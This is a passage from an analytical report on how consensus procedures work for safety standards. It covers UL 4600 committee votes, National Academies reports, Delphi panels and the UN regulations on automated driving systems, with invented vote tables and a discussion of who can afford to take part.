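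How much outsiders shaped the text is uncertain. The committee received hundreds of comments, and Underwriters Laboratories has not published how many led to changes. But Underwriters Laboratories released a review draft in October 2019, and Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* points readers to the December 2019 draft on which the committee voted. A reader could compare both drafts with the published edition, though it would take time.

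### How one total can hide two different votes

The following example is invented. A panel of 14 engineers and six other people needs 75% agreement for consensus, which means 15 votes out of 20. It votes on two proposals:

| | Proposal A, for | Proposal A, against | Proposal B, for | Proposal B, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 engineers | 14 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 others | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

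If the panel publishes only totals, both proposals show "75% agreement", but five of the six non-engineers oppose A and five of the six support B. Under ULSE's two-thirds rule, 14 votes would be enough, so the engineers would not need any votes from the others.

Reporting the votes by group would reveal the difference. ULSE's rules require the committee to receive only the totals for yes, no, abstaining and irrelevant votes. A breakdown by ULSE's eight categories would help, but it could still miss a split between professions, because engineers work for carmakers, universities and regulators.

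A stricter remedy is to require a majority within each group as well as overall. Proposal A would then fail. But three of the six non-engineers could block a proposal that the other 17 panel members supported. Such a veto would be a bad way to decide whether a test method measures braking distance correctly, though it is more defensible when the panel is deciding how much risk pedestrians should bear. Publishing the breakdown of votes by group gives nobody a veto and takes almost no effort. With groups this small, the breakdown should include the number of people as well as percentages, because one person changing sides shifts the smaller group's result by 17 percentage points.

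### How the National Academies write a consensus report

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit institutions that advise the American government. An appointed committee writes a report that its members are prepared to sign, rather than voting clause by clause.

The Academies and the sponsor first agree on a statement of task, which defines the question. The Academies then choose a provisional committee and publish the members' names and biographies for comment. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a federal agency can use advice it commissions from the Academies only if the committee is fairly balanced and no member has a relevant conflict of interest. The Academies can make an exception if they disclose the conflict and judge it unavoidable. The committee gathers evidence in meetings that are open to the public but deliberates in private,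 without the sponsor.

Outside experts then review the draft. The committee does not learn their names until publication and must respond to their comments before the Academies release the report. Committee members who still disagree can publish a dissent. The outside review is a much tougher test than the Assured Autonomy draft faced, because the reviewers have not spent months working with the people who wrote the text.

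The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. This is a sensible way to keep a study manageable, but it excludes a welfare tool that wrongly refuses somebody benefits. Outside reviewers may improve a committee's findings, but they have much less influence over the scope of its study.

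In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the committee's chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, described the central problem: machine-learning researchers may be content with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of about one in a billion. A 3% error rate is 30 million times higher than that. By the same reasoning as the mileage calculation, showing with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without an error. The comparison is rough, because one misread image may not cause an accident, but better sensors or redundancy would still have to close a very large gap.

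The report's committee also does not want people to trust these systems broadly, and thinks building trust means keeping the public informed of risks and benefits. That is more honest than a campaign to win acceptance, but informing people is only the third of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder, and it gives them no part in deciding which risks are worth taking.

The conflict-of-interest rules can exclude somebody who owns shares in a robotaxi company, but a professor who hopes for more funding for the whole field would probably not count as conflicted, since nearly every qualified candidate shares that hope. The report's recommendations are not binding. According to its subtitle, it offers a research agenda, so its proposals warrant the same caution as those of the workshops.

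### How the Delphi method works

A committee that meets in person may defer to its most senior or most talkative member. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to avoid this. The participants answer questionnaires separately, usually in these steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and ask an open question, such as what a robotaxi should do at a fire.
2. They turn the answers into statements, which the panel members rate anonymously, often from 1 to 9.
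3. Each member sees how the whole panel rated each statement, and often the reasons people gave.
4. Members rate the statements again and may change their minds.
5. The organisers stop after a set number of rounds, or once enough members agree.

Delphi studies vary considerably in how much agreement they count as consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) reviewed 100 of them and found that only 72 defined the term. Among those that used a percentage, the median threshold was 75%. Organisers should choose the threshold before seeing any ratings, because otherwise they can pick one that lets their preferred statements pass.

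Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) used this method to write DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting the first clinical trials of AI software that advises on patients' care but does not act alone. The checklist would cover a trial like DAISY's. They recruited experts from 20 kinds of stakeholder, with 123 people taking part in the first round and 138 in the second. Sixteen people then settled the final wording in a video meeting. The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

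In DECIDE-AI, at least 15 people in the second round had not answered the first, so any change in the ratings could come partly from new members rather than from people reconsidering. Sixteen people then made the final decisions in a meeting where they could see who was speaking, which removed the main protection of the anonymous rounds. The meeting may still have been worthwhile, because people can sort out awkward wording faster by talking.

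The organisers can publish the ratings by group and still keep the answers anonymous, because they know which group each answer came from.

### Whether formal consensus makes judgements more accurate

In an early RAND experiment, published in 1963, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. The experts came much closer to agreement, but nobody ever learned whether their estimates had become more accurate.

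An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Five panel members estimate how many emergency calls robotaxis block in a city each month:

| | Estimates | Average | Range | Error if the true number is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10, 20, 40, 60, 120 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Second round | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

The second round looks far more reliable but is equally wrong. The panel has also lost useful information, since the person who guessed 120 was closest to the truth and may have known something the others didn't.

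Experiments on questions with known answers have had mixed results. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed comparisons between Delphi and other ways of combining opinions. Delphi was more accurate than pooling people's separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, who are a poor substitute for a panel of specialists.

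Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) was much more negative. It found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and concluded that panels converge mainly because feedback pressures people to conform. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reported a similar result. In that study, 144 students answered factual questions, mostly about Switzerland, and some of them could see other people's answers. Those students' answers became more alike and their confidence grew, but the group did not become more accurate.

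Delphi therefore seems likely to do somewhat better than open discussion, particularly when members exchange reasons as well as scores. But agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy, because the procedure encourages agreement. Publishing the first-round ratings beside the final ones would help readers, since agreement that existed before anyone saw the feedback is stronger evidence.

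All these experiments depend on having a correct answer for comparison. No correct answer exists when a panel discusses how much risk a pedestrian should accept, so the choice of members matters more than the number of rounds.

### From a working group to a UN regulation

Governments sought agreement on the United Nations rules on automated driving. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as the developers. An expert group under the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations drafted the rules, and OICA, the international association of carmakers, took part in the discussions.

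There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the 1998 agreement also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that a regulation under the 1958 agreement needs a qualified majority of the parties present and voting, and one under the 1998 agreement needs their consensus.

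Both texts require a safety case, monitoring on the road and a safety management system, meaning the company's audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, monitoring and management system than on strict tests with pass marks. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, much as in Britain, with no numerical threshold. The governments, like the UL 4600 committee, found it easier to agree on what a company must explain than on how safe its vehicle must be. Safety cases were decades old by then, so the resemblance does not show that UL 4600 influenced the UN text.

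Campaigners could take part in the negotiations, but arriving late limited what they could change. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how technology affects animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts also noted that the draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and they put the proposal off until July, after the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a later proposal for the accompanying guidance would add children and animals to the examples of objects that matter for safety, including those "under the vehicle carriage". That example seems useful after the San Francisco collision.

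At the same meeting in May, the experts found that the drafting group had left out wording that everyone had already agreed to in a working paper, and they prepared corrections. Even under a formal procedure, drafters can omit an agreed point, but numbered papers make it possible to notice the omission.

### Whether the UN rules are in force

The forum approved both texts in June 2026, but neither has the same legal effect everywhere. The global technical regulation, under the 1998 agreement, does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country puts it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, a Chinese delegate had said the planned national rules were based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

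The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. But under the treaty notice sent to the parties on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027.

Under this procedure, silence counts as consent. If there were 60 parties, 13 would have to object to stop the regulation. Attendance at votes can also be low. When the forum voted on a change to another regulation, 35 of the 62 parties applying it were present, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the unanimous vote in favour came from 56% of the parties.

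The text will probably change again, because the drafting group has requested authority for a second phase of work, with final amendments due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Who can afford to take part, and what happens to dissent

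| Procedure | What it costs to take part | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|
| ULSE committee | Time to read and vote; members normally pay their own travel | Objectors get a written answer, and the committee sees the vote totals |
| National Academies study | Months of unpaid work, with travel paid | A member can publish a dissent; reviewers' comments stay confidential |
| Delphi study | A few questionnaires | It appears as a spread of ratings, if the organisers publish them |
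| UN regulation | Staff who can follow years of meetings in several countries | The UN tells all parties which of them objected |

Time is often a bigger obstacle to participation than money. Reading UL 4600 at three minutes a page takes about 14 hours, not counting the time to write comments. A carmaker can pay an engineer to do this, but a small charity may have nobody to spare. A ULSE member who misses two ballots in a row can receive a warning, and may lose their seat after missing the next. This rule keeps the committee working, but it also tends to remove the busiest volunteers.

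ULSE may pay for consumers, academics and officials to attend meetings if they ask, and anyone who registers can read the standard online for free. An appeal that reaches a hearing costs $1,000, though ULSE can reduce or waive the fee for hardship. Since its 2025 revision, ULSE no longer hears appeals on technical grounds. A consumer group that thinks the committee has made a dangerous mistake can complain that the procedure was unfair, but otherwise it has to submit a new proposal and win two-thirds of the votes.

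A government can make it cheaper to take part by consulting its own public. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, did this for the UN rules with its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), so Americans could object without travelling to Geneva. But the expert negotiators had already approved the draft in January, after about ten years of work. By then, a comment could more easily influence how the United States voted on or applied the rules than what the rules required.
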